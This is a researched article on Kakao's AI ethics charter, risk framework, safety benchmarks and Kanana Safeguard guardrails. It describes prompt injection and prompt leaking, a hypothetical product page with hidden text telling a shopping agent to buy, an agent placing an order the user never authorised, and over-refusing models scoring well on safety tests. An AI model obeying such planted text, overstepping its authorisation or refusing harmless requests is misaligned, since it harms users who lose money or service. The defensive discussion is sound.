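# Kakao's AI ethics and safety work, from the 2018 algorithm ethics charter to Kanana Safeguard

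## The algorithm ethics charter of 2018 and its revisions

Kakao is a South Korean internet company best known for the messenger KakaoTalk. Its affiliates include a bank, a payment service, games and entertainment companies, and Kakao Mobility, which runs the taxi-hailing app Kakao T. In January 2018, Kakao published its algorithm ethics charter, a short list of principles for its algorithms. It added a risk-management framework, the AI Safety Initiative, in October 2024, and in May 2025 it released three open guardrail models, which label messages to and from an AI as safe or unsafe. The charter's successors still supply the ethical part of the AI Safety Initiative.

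In 2018 Kakao also ran the web portal Daum. Kakao's algorithms ranked Daum's search results, picked articles for its news pages and decided which driver received a taxi call. Outsiders could see little of this. In Ranking Digital Rights' *2018 Corporate Accountability Index* (2018), which scored internet companies on what they disclose about free expression and privacy, Kakao came sixth of twelve with 49 percent. The researchers faulted it for publishing no figures on posts and accounts removed under its own terms of service. They stopped collecting evidence on 12 January 2018, nineteen days before the charter appeared, so the score reflects Kakao's disclosure before the charter.

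Korean lawyers and regulators were already asking who checks such systems. Choi (2017), in *디지털사회 법제연구(Ⅴ)*, a study of "algorithmic neutrality" for the Korea Legislation Research Institute, argued that the law lagged behind the economic importance of algorithms and called for legislation to ensure their fair and neutral use. In August 2017, the month the study appeared, a search company changed how it ranked videos. The Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC), the competition regulator, later penalised it for giving its own video department better information about the change than it gave outside partners. The Supreme Court ruled for the company in November 2025, in *2023두38219 시정명령및과징금납부명령취소* (2025), a judgment that omits the company's name. By March 2021, suspicion had spread well beyond search. In a brief on business ethics that month, ACRC, the government's anti-corruption commission, recorded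 the complaint that platform companies used technology to exert power and avoided rules that applied to older industries.

### What Kakao promised

The Korean wording of 31 January 2018 survives in Center for Research Ethics Information's *'인공지능(AI) 윤리 가이드라인'의 중요성과 국가별 대응 현황*, a survey of Korean AI ethics guidelines. It has five clauses, here in paraphrase:

1. Basic principle: Kakao keeps all its work on algorithms within the ethics of society, and through it pursues the benefit and happiness of humanity.
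2. Discrimination: Kakao guards against intentional social discrimination in the results of algorithms.
3. Training data: Kakao collects, analyses and uses data in line with social ethics.
4. Independence: Kakao manages algorithms strictly, so that nobody can arbitrarily damage or influence them.
5. Explanation: to keep users' trust, Kakao explains its algorithms sincerely, as far as this does not harm its competitiveness.

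The first and third clauses rest on "social ethics", which Kakao does not define, so it is hard to see how anyone could find that the company had broken them. The second is more specific, but the word "intentional" narrows it considerably. Software usually discriminates without anyone intending it, because its training data are skewed or because the quantity it optimises happens to correlate with membership of some group. On its current English page, *AI Ethics*, Kakao instead promises to "ensure that algorithms shall not generate biased results". This is much harder to keep because it concerns outcomes, regardless of intent.

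Clause 4 has a similar gap. It clearly forbids an employee from tampering with a news ranking as a favour to somebody, but it forbids a company from openly designing a ranking around its own commercial interest only if that counts as "arbitrary".

Clause 5 matters most in practice, because outsiders can hardly check the other four without an explanation. Kakao reserved the right to withhold anything that would hurt its competitiveness, and it named nobody else to judge what qualifies. It also gave users no way to request an explanation or contest a refusal. Reservations of this kind were common in Korea at the time. In November 2019 the Korea Communications Commission, the broadcasting and telecoms regulator, published principles under which companies explain their services without infringing their own legitimate interests. According to the Center for Research Ethics Information, the commission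 also set a minimum requirement that a company whose service has harmed users' basic rights should be able to explain the main factors behind the prediction or decision. Kakao's clause has no such minimum. Kakao was among the firms the commission consulted.

Kakao has since added three clauses, and the page now lists eight. The August 2019 clause, on inclusion, commits the company to technology that will "embrace our society". The July 2020 clause prioritizes protecting children and young people from inappropriate information and threats, starting at the design stage. According to Kakao (2021), the company also wrote a ban on sexual crimes against minors into its operating policy that month, giving this clause an enforceable counterpart that most of the others lack. The May 2022 clause, on privacy, covers the whole process of designing and running services that use algorithms. Lee reported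 in *Kakao Launches 3rd Privacy Advisory Committee and Revises Algorithm Ethics Charter* that a newly appointed outside panel of law professors, attorneys and other academics added it as its first act.

### From a charter to a checklist

Kakao describes the charter as the first of its kind from a Korean company. It made the same claim for its technology ethics committee, set up in July 2022 and called the Tech for Good Committee in English. The committee was to check the group's services against AI ethics rules, assess risks and make algorithms more transparent (Kakao, 2022). The head of Kakao's technology division chaired it, and its members included the chief technology officers of several affiliates, including Kakao Mobility. All the members Kakao named worked for the group.

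The committee's first major product was the group AI ethics principles of March 2023, titled "Guidelines for Responsible AI", which extended the charter to Kakao's affiliates. Asia Economy's *Kakao Publishes First Technology Ethics Report* (2023) listed the additions as ethical data collection and training, vigilance against social bias, and wider explanation of algorithms. There were nine principles at first, including new ones on human rights, security and user protection. Kakao also made two important changes in wording. The non-discrimination principle no longer contains the word "intentional", and Kakao now undertakes to be wary of AI that causes discrimination on grounds such as gender, race, origin or religion. The transparency principle requires the company to keep telling users what AI in a service is for, how the service uses it and what the risks are. However, in the English text,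 *AI ethical principles and AI risk management framework*, Kakao still explains only "to the extent that it does not impair corporate competitiveness".

In November 2023 Kakao finished a self-assessment tool of 63 questions, arranged by the stages of an AI system's life and tied to the nine principles. During 2024 it shortened this to a "core checklist for safe AI" that every participating affiliate could use. The checklist has seven items across four stages, from planning and data collection through development to operation. Kakao's second annual technology ethics report, *2024 카카오 그룹 기술윤리 보고서* (2024), describes the review process. Before a launch or an update, the affiliate's technology or AI lead fills in the form, lawyers review it, the chief executive signs it, and the group's ethics body receives and keeps it. The signature makes it hard for the chief executive to claim ignorance later.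 But the people who check the service work for the company that wants to launch it, and Kakao concedes that a completed form cannot guarantee that every risk has been caught.

In April 2024 Kakao turned the committee into the Group Technology Ethics Subcommittee, which keeps the forms, and widened the membership from eight companies to ten. The old committee had shared information and sought consensus, while the subcommittee sets uniform policy for the whole group as what Kakao calls a "control tower". Its chair, Lee Sang-ho, came from Kanana X, the unit in charge of Kakao's AI services. This gives the subcommittee a chair with technical knowledge, but it also means that a leader from the unit building the products oversees their ethics.

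Kakao added a tenth principle, "user agency", in November 2024. In it, the company commits to preventing people from depending on AI so heavily that they lose autonomy or suffer physical, mental or social harm. Kakao said over-reliance on imperfect systems had endangered lives in some cases, but did not name any.

Kakao (2024) presented the clause at a United Nations forum in Geneva and quoted the ethics professor Byeon Sun-yong, who called it a crucial response to overdependence on AI. Byeon had helped write the clause, so this assessment is not independent. The clause is part of the group principles, not the charter, which still has eight clauses.

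The newest standards cover AI agents, systems that take actions as well as answer questions. Ha Jin-hwa, a senior manager in Kakao's AI safety team, introduced two sets of them at the company's developer conference on 13 October 2026 (박, 2026, *카카오 "AI 윤리, 선언만으론 부족"…서비스 전 과정 위험 관리*). "Spirit" contains the criteria: safety, privacy, inclusion, responsibility, user agency, and transparency and reliability. "Norma" covers how staff apply those criteria, and builds on the three values and seven principles of South Korea's national AI ethics standards. Ha argued that each of an agent's answers can be fine while the chain of actions behind it goes wrong, so designers should decide at the planning stage which data and permissions each action needs and where a human supervises. Testers can then check the product against those limits. A new checklist matches controls to the risk of each service. All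 three documents were still in the last stage of internal and external review in October, so there is no record yet of how they work in practice.

The record of the earlier layers mostly lists activities. Asia Economy's *Kakao Publishes '2024 Group Technology Ethics Report'... Enhancing Safety and Transparency* (2024) reported 40 activities for that year, and Kakao's own list mixes risk assessments with security certificates and a simplified KakaoTalk manual. The 2025 report added a checklist for protecting children and young people that draws on UN and UNICEF standards, according to Asia Economy's *Kakao Publishes '2025 Technology Ethics Report'... Develops Youth Protection Checklist* (2025).

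The 2024 report gives one measured result, for Safebot, the filter Kakao runs on news comments. Kakao says the monthly number of comments deleted after user reports fell by 94.7 percent between late 2020 and 2023. The company measured this itself, and the number would also fall if people wrote or reported fewer comments.

### The taxi dispatch case

Kakao Mobility's dispatch algorithm is a harder test because a regulator and a court have both examined it. Some drivers on Kakao T belong to the company's own franchise, Kakao T Blue, and others only use the app. When a passenger requested an ordinary taxi, the algorithm first offered the ride to a nearby driver recommended by an AI model, based on factors that included how often the driver accepted calls. If that driver refused, the algorithm offered the ride to other drivers in order of estimated arrival time.

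In February 2023 the KFTC fined Kakao Mobility 27.1 billion won, about $20 million, and ordered it to correct its conduct. According to *Antitrust Litigation 2025*, a summary by Korean competition lawyers (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the KFTC found that the company had adjusted its algorithm to favour Kakao T Blue taxis, while other taxis got the less profitable rides of under a kilometre. Kakao Mobility held more than 90 percent of the taxi-hailing app market, so the other drivers had few alternatives.

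Kakao Mobility sued, arguing that AI dispatch served consumers, as Asia Economy's *'271 Billion Won Fine' Kakao Mobility Files Administrative Lawsuit* reported (the headline figure is ten times too high). According to the company, the algorithm selects a driver who is likely to accept, so that the passenger gets a taxi sooner. Franchise drivers accept more calls because they don't know the destination when a call arrives and so can't turn down unattractive trips. The algorithm therefore sends them more calls.

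The Seoul High Court annulled the fine and the orders on 22 May 2025 (Lee, 2025, *Kakao Mobility defeats self-preferencing allegations in appellate court ruling*). Jeon and colleagues think the court accepted the acceptance-rate argument and saw no intent to favour one group of drivers. Kim & Chang, which won the case and is not a neutral source, adds that the judges considered the two groups of drivers too different to compare and found the KFTC's figures on lost income unreliable because they mixed in unrelated factors. The KFTC appealed, according to MLex's *Kakao Mobility faces South Korea Supreme Court appeal over self-preferencing ruling*.

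The charter did not formally bind Kakao Mobility at the time of the fine. Its clauses refer to Kakao, the group principles came out a month after the fine, and Kakao Mobility adopted both documents only in 2024. However, Kakao Mobility's chief technology officer had sat since July 2022 on the committee responsible for algorithm transparency across the group, so the company was familiar with the principles.

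If the charter had applied, Kakao Mobility would have complied with the Korean clause 2 on the High Court's view of the facts, since nobody intended to discriminate. Under the English version, however, a dispatch system that steadily sends more work to the company's own franchisees might well count as producing "biased results", whatever the reason. The group principle would probably not help an independent driver, because its examples are personal traits such as gender and religion, and membership of a taxi franchise is not a personal trait. Kakao Mobility did better on explanation, describing the dispatch system on its website in 2022. In 2024, after repeated requests from taxi associations, it began to phase in a method that sends the first offer simultaneously to one driver chosen by the AI model and another chosen by arrival time alone. Kakao counts this change among its ethics activities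 for the year, but the timing suggests that the fine and the associations' requests contributed at least as much as the charter.

A second case relates more directly to the charter's competitiveness reservation. The KFTC found that Kakao Mobility had demanded confidential business data from four rival taxi franchises and cut off ordinary calls to their drivers when the rivals refused. Asia Economy's *'Call Blocking' Abuse* put the fine at 72.4 billion won when the KFTC announced it in October 2024, but Jeon and colleagues give 15.1 billion. At the criminal trial over the same conduct in June 2026, the defence argued that nobody can force even a monopolist to share the source of its competitiveness, according to the newspaper 이데일리's *'콜 차단 의혹' 카카오모빌리티 "거래상 지위 남용 조건 충족 안 해"* (2026). Clause 5 of the charter protects much the same interest.

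*과징금 취소돼도 남는 청구서⋯소송 수년, 비용ㆍ낙인은 기업 몫* (조, 2026) reported at the end of November 2026 that both disputes with the KFTC were still pending, the dispatch case before the Supreme Court and the call-blocking case before the Seoul High Court.

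## The AI Safety Initiative of 2024 and its second version

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments held a summit on AI in Seoul. Companies made two sets of voluntary promises there, and Kakao signed only the weaker one.

Sixteen companies accepted the stronger set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, on 21 May. The full text is archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, in France. In it, the company sets thresholds for the risks it would consider intolerable without further safeguards, and explains how it chose them. It then checks how close its models come to those thresholds. If safeguards cannot keep the risk below a threshold, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Signatories also explain what part, if any,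 governments, academics and the public play in assessing the risks.

Naver and Samsung Electronics are the only Korean companies among the sixteen. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), more organisations joined in an update on 7 February 2025. Kakao's framework had been public for over three months by then, so Kakao did not write it to meet the Commitments.

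Kakao did sign the Seoul AI Business Pledge of 22 May, along with thirteen other companies, including Naver, Google and OpenAI. It is the only promise Kakao mentions in its own account of the summit. The Korea Times (2024) quoted a description of it as "a voluntary commitment". The text, in "The World and Japan" Database's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), covers topics from watermarks to help for small businesses. In one paragraph, on risk management, the companies promise internal policies to find and evaluate risks, feed the results of evaluations back into development, and monitor and respond to safety incidents. They also say they will work "in line with" several international initiatives, including the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The pledge sets no thresholds or deadline and doesn't require companies to publish a framework.

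The AI Safety Initiative fits a loose pledge Kakao had made, but publishing the framework was Kakao's own choice. The pledge may not have prompted it, since Kakao had set up the AI Safety team, which developed the framework, in April 2024, a month before the summit.

### The three parts

Kakao presented the AI Safety Initiative on 23 October 2024 at its developer conference. The company shortens the name to "Kakao ASI", where ASI does not mean artificial superintelligence. The initiative applies to an AI system from design through testing and release to later updates, and has three parts.

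The first is the group AI ethics principles, which serve as the basis for decisions about risk.

The second is a cycle in which staff identify risks, assess them and respond, then start again as the system changes. Kakao distinguishes technical risks, which come from the AI, from ethical risks, which come from people. Ethical risks include harm from negligence or mistakes as well as deliberate misuse, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Establishes AI Risk Management System Kakao ASI... Proactive Risk Identification*. A chatbot that invents a medicine dose would presumably be a technical risk, and a user who gets it to write a scam message an ethical one. Kakao separates the two because it thinks each needs its own form of assessment, and that assessing them separately makes it easier to set priorities.

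The line is hard to draw in some of the most common cases. If a chatbot repeats a stereotype, the AI produced the sentence, but people chose the training data and decided the model was ready. Kakao doesn't explain how it would classify this. The classification could affect the fix, because "technical" suggests retraining or filtering the model, while "ethical" suggests changing how staff collect data.

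The third part is a review structure with three levels:

- The AI Safety team runs the risk cycle, shares the results and keeps the framework up to date.
- The ERM Committee, which manages risk across the whole company (the letters stand for enterprise risk management), reviews those results and decides which matters need a decision from senior management. It has existed since December 2022 and meets on the last Thursday of each month.
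- Senior management gives final approval for release.

The committee is older than the framework and deals with every kind of business risk, so AI problems reach executives by a route they already use. The first level is weaker. In 2024 the AI Safety team belonged to Kanana X, the AI services unit, and the team's listed duties included improving Kakao's public image on AI. That duty gave the team some reason to play down bad findings, although the committee above the team doesn't belong to Kanana X. *Kakao Launches External Advisory Panel on AI Ethics* (Lee, 2026) reports that Kakao added a panel of seven outside experts from universities, the legal profession and international organisations in July 2026. The panel's advice feeds into internal AI policy, which gives it much less power than a vote on whether to release a particular product.

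### One feature from planning to release

Suppose Kakao plans a chatbot in KakaoTalk that suggests birthday presents for a user's friends. This hypothetical example follows Kakao's own steps.

The product team starts with the core checklist. Kakao names only two of the checklist's seven items in its English guide, bias and transparency, so this example covers only those. At the planning and design stage, the team decides what the chatbot may read and how to tell users that an AI is making the suggestions. At the data stage, it looks for skews in past purchases, such as cosmetics for women and gadgets for men. During development, it can test whether the suggestions change when only the friend's gender changes. In the last stage, operation and monitoring, it checks whether the problem returns once people use the feature. The finished form then goes to the lawyers and the chief executive. Kakao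 has since added human rights criteria to the checklist (Kakao (2025)).

The AI Safety team's own review has four steps. First, the product team requests a review. Second, the AI Safety team consults colleagues in privacy, law, security, external affairs and public relations, then sends back an opinion with its safety test results. The tests might show, for example, that the chatbot recommends wine to a fifteen-year-old and that a user can coax it into revealing what a friend bought last year. Third, the product team fixes these faults. Fourth, the AI Safety team gives its final opinion.

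When the remaining risk is acceptable, the team reports to the company-wide risk organisation, and the feature can launch after approval. Kim Kyung-hoon, who leads the AI Safety team, described these final steps at the developer conference on 13 October 2026 (박, 2026, *AI 에이전트 위험 사전에 잡는다…카카오, 세이프티 장치 마련 속도*). Kim also acknowledged that putting every service through the whole process is hard. For services that don't go through it, Kakao relies on documents it distributes in advance: the checklist, a policy on staff use of generative AI, and guidelines on building generative AI services, transparency and the safe use of AI in development.

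This concession means that the three-level review, the most demanding part of the framework, covers only some of Kakao's AI services. A birthday-present chatbot might well be released after only the checklist. At least in 박's account, Kim gave no rule for deciding which services get the full review. Kakao Bank, an affiliate with its own system, does have such a rule. It rates each AI model as high, medium or low risk, and its list of requirements is optional only for low-risk models (Kakao).

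### No stated stopping point

Neither the English guide nor the 2024 technology ethics report names a capability or a level of risk at which Kakao would stop developing a model or refuse to release it. Signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments have to name such a limit. Kakao's condition for final approval is that a model has completed its risk assessment, so even a model with terrible results can meet it. Kim's "acceptable" level would be a real limit if Kakao defined it. The Kakao chapter of the 2024 report also lists no service that the review delayed or stopped.

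Kakao has a fair excuse for part of this. The Commitments cover only frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and the Kanana models that Kakao tested in August 2026 are small enough to target phones. They would probably never reach a threshold for helping to build biological weapons.

A threshold can also cover everyday harm. Kakao could announce, for example, that it will not release a chatbot that gives unsafe answers to more than a certain share of test questions about suicide. Without such a limit, outsiders cannot tell whether the company has broken its own framework, and a manager under pressure to launch has no fixed standard to cite. Kakao can now set one because it has started to measure its models on a common scale.

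### The evaluation platform and AssurAI

Kakao staff used to assess models by hand, putting questions from a test set to each model, collecting the answers and scoring the dangers. This became impractical as the number of models and services grew, so Kakao built a platform to do the work, provisionally called the Kakao AI Safety Evaluation Platform. Developers use its results as a reference, and according to Kim, a low score doesn't automatically block anything. The company stores the logs to guide later decisions.

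The platform uses two sets of test questions. One is Kakao's own, built around its services and Korean society. The other is AssurAI, a public benchmark that Lim, Han and colleagues (2025) developed because most safety tests are in English and miss risks specific to Korea. The researchers came from KAIST and two other universities, the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), the data company Selectstar, and Kakao.

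The researchers began with a list of 35 risk factors, adapting 30 from one existing catalogue of AI risks and five from another. Most are familiar, such as hate speech, fraud, weapons and child sexual abuse. The last five are broader and include job quality, the monopolisation of AI by a few companies, and users' loss of autonomy, which is also the subject of Kakao's tenth ethics principle. They chose factors partly for how easy it would be to write test items, and did not aim for a complete catalogue.

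Specialists at five laboratories wrote the first tenth of the items, and paid crowd workers used these as models for the rest. Three people independently labelled each item, and outside experts looked for errors and bias. The finished dataset has 11,480 items, of which 9,560 are text and the rest involve images, video or audio. About a third are plain questions. Others ask the model to play a role, reason step by step or continue a conversation that drifts towards a dangerous subject. The dataset deliberately covers some subjects more than others, with 1,000 items on discrimination and 900 on privacy violations.

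Lim and colleagues then tried the text items on four openly available models. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored each answer from 1 (risky) to 5 (safe). EXAONE 3.5, from the Korean company LG, averaged 3.90, Qwen 2.5 3.87, Mistral 3.79 and Llama 3.1 3.30. Only Llama's score differed significantly from the others. All four did poorly on prompts that required them to answer within set constraints. The benchmark can therefore identify a clearly weaker model, but this trial did not show that it can rank models with similar scores.

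### The Kanana-2 results

On 18 August 2026 Kakao published its platform's results for two small language models, Kanana-2-1.3B-Instruct and Kanana-2-3B-Instruct. The numbers in the names are billions of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, and Kakao made the smaller model by cutting parameters from the larger. It used AssurAI's 9,560 text items and all 35 risk categories, which it regrouped into five: social risks, sexual content and child protection, crime, violence, and violations of rights. Another language model judged the answers against fixed criteria. Kakao compared its models with Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen in similar sizes, and Asia Business Daily's *Kakao's Lightweight AI Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Google and Alibaba in Safety Evaluation* gave the overall scores:

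| Comparison | Kanana-2 | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanana-2-1.3B and models of similar size | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Kanana-2-3B and models of similar size | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

The smaller model did well on crime, and the larger one beat its rivals on rights and on sexual content and child protection, according to *Kakao’s Lightweight Language Model ‘Kanana-2’ Outperforms Global Models in Safety Assessment* (Kim, 2026). Kim reports no lead for either model on social risks or violence.

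Kanana-2-1.3B's lead over Qwen is large enough to take seriously, but its lead of 0.02 over the smaller Gemma is less secure. If the score is the share of safe answers and every item is independent, a gap this large would rarely occur by chance across 9,560 items. However, many items on the same risk resemble each other, so they carry less information than the same number of independent items would. In the trial by Lim and colleagues, which compared averages across the 35 risks, EXAONE's lead of 0.11 over Mistral, equivalent to nearly 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, was not significant. The two tests may have scored answers differently, but this rough comparison suggests treating Kanana-2-1.3B and Gemma as about equal.

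The judge may be a bigger source of error than chance. A language model can consistently score one style of refusal higher than others, and adding more test items doesn't correct that bias. Comparing a sample of its verdicts with human ones would show how far to trust it, but neither newspaper reports such a comparison or names the judge. They also don't report how often the models refused harmless requests, and a model that refuses nearly everything can score well on safety while being useless.

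Kakao was also involved in every stage. It helped to build AssurAI, and three of its employees, apparently including Kim Kyung-hoon, are among the paper's authors. During construction the company tried the items on commercial models, and the researchers used the results to revise the dataset. Kakao then chose the competitors, ran the test and supplied the charts that newspapers printed, according to the credits in *카카오 카나나2, 안전성서 구글·알리바바 AI 제쳤다* (변, 2026). There is no sign that Kakao trained Kanana-2 on the test questions, but it knew them well, and a developer who knows what a test contains can improve on those points without meaning to cheat. Since AssurAI is public, another laboratory could repeat the comparison fairly cheaply. Kim briefly mentions the closest thing to an outside check so far, a government-backed evaluation in December 2025 in which an earlier Kanana model scored above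 similar-sized models from Meta and Mistral.

Kakao released both models on 28 July, three weeks before it published the scores, although Kim Kyung-hoon called the exercise a way of checking open models in advance. The company says it will now extend routine pre-release safety tests to all the models it makes public. It has not announced a pass mark, so Kanana-2's score of 0.70 can be compared with those of two competitors but does not show whether the model is safe enough.

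### Version 2.0

Kakao revised its framework mainly because a test of this kind covers what a model writes but not what an AI agent does. Kim presented the AI Safety Initiative 2.0 at the October 2026 conference. The ethics principles remain the foundation, and staff still identify, assess and respond to risks. The new element is a more detailed classification, with three types of risk divided into five risks and then into twelve detailed ones. Each detailed risk is to have its own test scenarios, from which Kakao draws up guidelines for technical safeguards. 박 reports the numbers but not the names of the categories, so it is impossible to judge whether the classification has gaps or what happened to the old split between technical and ethical risks.

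More is public about the five areas that Kakao wants to control in agents, which Ha Jin-hwa of the AI Safety team set out on the same day, using examples from Anthropic and Microsoft (박). They are who holds control, the agent's goals, its permissions, the resources it consults and its interactions. The birthday chatbot shows what each could involve if Kakao turned it into an agent that also buys the present:

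- Control: does the user confirm the payment, or does the agent simply pay?
- Goals: is the agent looking for something the friend would like, or for whatever earns the most commission?
- Permissions: can it read the whole chat history and charge a card, or only search the shop?
- Resources: what happens if a product page contains hidden text telling the agent to buy that product?
- Interactions: what may it reveal to a seller's own agent?

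Ha said that users must be able to understand what an agent does, make choices, and step in when necessary. This is difficult because people use agents to avoid watching every step.

The plan's most concrete safeguard is a mechanism that detects, at each step, whether an agent has gone beyond what the user allowed. Kim argued that agents need this check, while for a chatbot it is enough to look at what it says. For example, if the user asked for three suggestions and the agent places an order, the check should catch the order even if every message was polite and every suggestion harmless.

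Such a check needs a precise record of what the user authorised, and people rarely give one. "Sort out a present for my sister" might or might not include paying for it. A narrow interpretation makes the agent keep interrupting the user, while a broad one lets through actions the user didn't mean to authorise. Fixed limits, such as requiring confirmation before any payment, avoid much of this problem for the riskiest actions. They also fit Ha's advice to decide permissions and points of human supervision at the design stage.

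This check did not yet exist in October 2026. Kim promised to build it and apply it to services as soon as possible, but gave no date. In August, Kakao was also still planning to extend its safety evaluations to agents and to models that handle images and sound. It was already using the checklist, the review by the AI Safety team and the evaluation platform, which had produced published scores for two text models. Kakao says version 2.0 is in operation, but it has published no test of an agent under it.

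## The Kanana Safeguard guardrail models

Tests before release can't cover everything people will type into a chatbot, so many companies add a guardrail model to check messages while the service is running. Kakao released three of these models on 27 May 2025 under the name Kanana Safeguard. Anyone can download them from Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and the Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use, modification and redistribution. In its announcement, Kakao (2025) described itself as the first Korean company to release three such models as open source. Because the models are open, rivals and one more neutral organisation have tested them, whereas nobody outside Kakao can test its checklists or review meetings.

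### Why Kakao built three models

| Model | Parameters | Reads | Detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | 8 billion | User messages and AI replies | Hate speech (S1), bullying (S2), sexual material (S3), crime (S4), sexual exploitation of children (S5), self-harm or suicide (S6), misinformation (S7) |
| Siren | 8 billion | User messages | Age-restricted content (I1), professional advice (I2), personal information (I3), intellectual property (I4) |
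| Prompt | 2.1 billion | User messages | Attempts to manipulate the AI service, including prompt injection and prompt leaking |

Prompt injection is an attempt to override a developer's instructions to an AI, and prompt leaking is an attempt to make the AI reveal them.

Kakao's *AI's self-protection system* gives three reasons for splitting the work between models. First, sexual content and attacks on the software are such different problems that a single model might blur its criteria and do worse on both. Second, the models need different information. If someone asks whether soju, a Korean spirit, will disinfect a cut hand, the question alone shows that a wrong answer could hurt them, so the service can show a warning before the AI replies. If someone suggests secretly photographing an exam paper, the risk depends largely on whether the AI helps or refuses. Third, large models are slow and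 expensive, so Kakao wanted a small one for the simpler judgements.

The saving is modest for a service that uses all three guardrails, which together have 18.1 billion parameters, about six times as many as the larger Kanana-2 model.

The categories build on those of MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium that publishes AI safety benchmarks, with Korean additions. Bullying and misinformation are probably among the additions, since neither is in the list of twelve MLCommons hazards that *SGuard-v1* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) gives. Siren's first category follows South Korea's Juvenile Protection Act and covers subjects such as alcohol, tobacco and gambling. MLCommons also has separate categories for defamation and for weapons of mass harm that Kakao lacks, though Safeguard may catch some of these cases as crime.

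### From message to verdict

In a service that uses all three models, the guardrails check a user's message before the chatbot processes it. If the user asks how to steal a friend's belongings, Safeguard labels the message UNSAFE-S4, the code for crime. The service's own software can then block the message, show a warning or let the chatbot answer.

If the chatbot does answer, Safeguard classifies the question and the reply together as a second check. Advice on hiding the stolen item in a bag makes the conversation unsafe. A refusal is safe, and so is a reply explaining that theft is illegal and betrays the friend's trust. Kakao recommends checking both the question and the reply because a user can ask the chatbot to disguise the wording of its reply, which a check of the reply alone might miss.

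Each verdict is a single token, the unit in which a language model produces text. Each token requires another round of computation, and an expression such as UNSAFE-S4 would normally take three to six tokens, so Kakao added it to the model's vocabulary as one. This makes the guardrail faster and its output easy for software to read, but the verdict comes without an explanation.

Kakao trained Safeguard on hand-labelled and synthetic Korean examples. According to Kakao's model card, *Kanana Safeguard 8B*, the data include safe replies to harmful questions, to reduce false positives. Without them, every harmful question in the training data would come with an "unsafe" label, and the model could learn to react to the question and ignore the reply, flagging even a refusal to help with a theft.

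Kakao had no Korean data for Prompt at the start. Its developers first used a language model to translate foreign attack prompts, but the prompts disrupted that model too. They switched to conventional machine translation, then used a language model to find prompts whose meaning had changed, and retranslated or deleted them. Experts wrote examples of attacks missing from the foreign datasets, and a language model generated more.

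### What an F1 score hides

Most published results for these models are F1 scores. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged messages that are unsafe, with recall, the share of unsafe messages that the guardrail flags. The score is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either number is low.

In a hypothetical example, two guardrails each screen the same 100 unsafe and 100 safe messages. Guardrail A flags 95 of the unsafe messages and 20 of the safe ones. Its precision is 95 ÷ 115, or 0.83, its recall is 0.95, and its F1 is 0.88. Guardrail B flags 80 of the unsafe messages and one of the safe ones. Its precision is 0.99, its recall is 0.80, and its F1 is also 0.88.

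The two guardrails tie on the test but would behave very differently in a real service, where most messages are harmless. Suppose the service receives 100,000 messages a day, of which 1,000 are unsafe:

| | Guardrail A | Guardrail B |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on the test | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 1% |
| Unsafe messages caught, out of 1,000 | 950 | 800 |
| Harmless messages blocked, out of 99,000 | 19,800 | 990 |

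Guardrail A catches 150 more unsafe messages, but it blocks almost 19,000 more harmless ones. The false positive rate therefore matters at least as much as F1 to anyone choosing a guardrail, and F1 alone is not enough to calculate it.

### Kakao's own scores

According to Kakao's model card, Safeguard scored an F1 of 0.946 on an internal Korean test set, ahead of Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and OpenAI's GPT-4o. If half the items in that set were unsafe, the false positive rate could be anywhere from zero to about 11 percent. Siren scored 0.926 on its own internal set, against 0.862 for GPT-4o, 0.692 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.652 for ShieldGemma, according to its card, *Kanana Safeguard-Siren*.

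Kakao built the test data because it found little suitable material in Korean. It sorted the items into four levels, from cases every model must get right to sentences that are long, complex or full of errors. An overall score depends heavily on how many items come from each level.

The competing models were also at a disadvantage. According to *Llama Guard*, a documentation page by the company Mozilla.ai, Meta trained Llama Guard 3 to moderate eight languages, which do not include Korean. Siren flags innocent requests for medical or tax advice, which a general safety model has little reason to call unsafe, so the other guardrails' low scores on Siren's test may partly reflect different definitions of unsafe. The comparison with GPT-4o is more informative, although it is a general-purpose model that OpenAI did not build for this task.

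Llama Guard 3 is no longer a strong competitor. In *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a paper presenting a newer guardrail, Llama Guard 3 averages 70.5 on six tests of AI replies, while the same-sized version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard averages 83.6.

### Tests by rivals

The telecoms company KT tested Safeguard in *Content Binary Guard*, the model card for its own guardrail, which it published on Hugging Face under the name K-intelligence. On KT's internal data, Safeguard had an F1 score of 93.45 out of 100, above Llama Guard 3's 82.05. On Kor Ethical QA, an open Korean dataset, Safeguard scored 80.20, below Llama Guard 3's 83.29. KT's own model scored about 98 on both.

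KT also reports the average of each model's false positive rate and miss rate, which helps explain the drop. For Safeguard on Kor Ethical QA, this average is 24.46 percent. If half the items are unsafe, which the card does not specify, the two numbers imply that Safeguard caught about 99 percent of the unsafe replies but also flagged about 48 percent of the safe ones. By the same calculation, Llama Guard 3 flagged almost no safe replies and missed about 29 percent of the unsafe ones. On KT's internal data, Safeguard's calculated false positive rate is only about 2 percent.

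KT's guardrail classifies replies alone, while Safeguard normally classifies a reply together with the question. The card doesn't specify whether Safeguard was given the questions in this test. Without them, it may have had trouble recognising a safe answer to a harmful request.

Samsung SDS, Samsung's IT services arm, also compared Safeguard with its own content filter. On Samsung's internal Korean data, Lee and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.896 for Safeguard and 0.900 for Samsung's filter. On five English datasets, Safeguard averaged 0.76 and Samsung's filter 0.83. Because KT and Samsung had no reason to overstate a competitor's performance, their Korean scores of about 0.93 and 0.90 are better evidence than Kakao's 0.946 that Safeguard recognises harmful Korean text.

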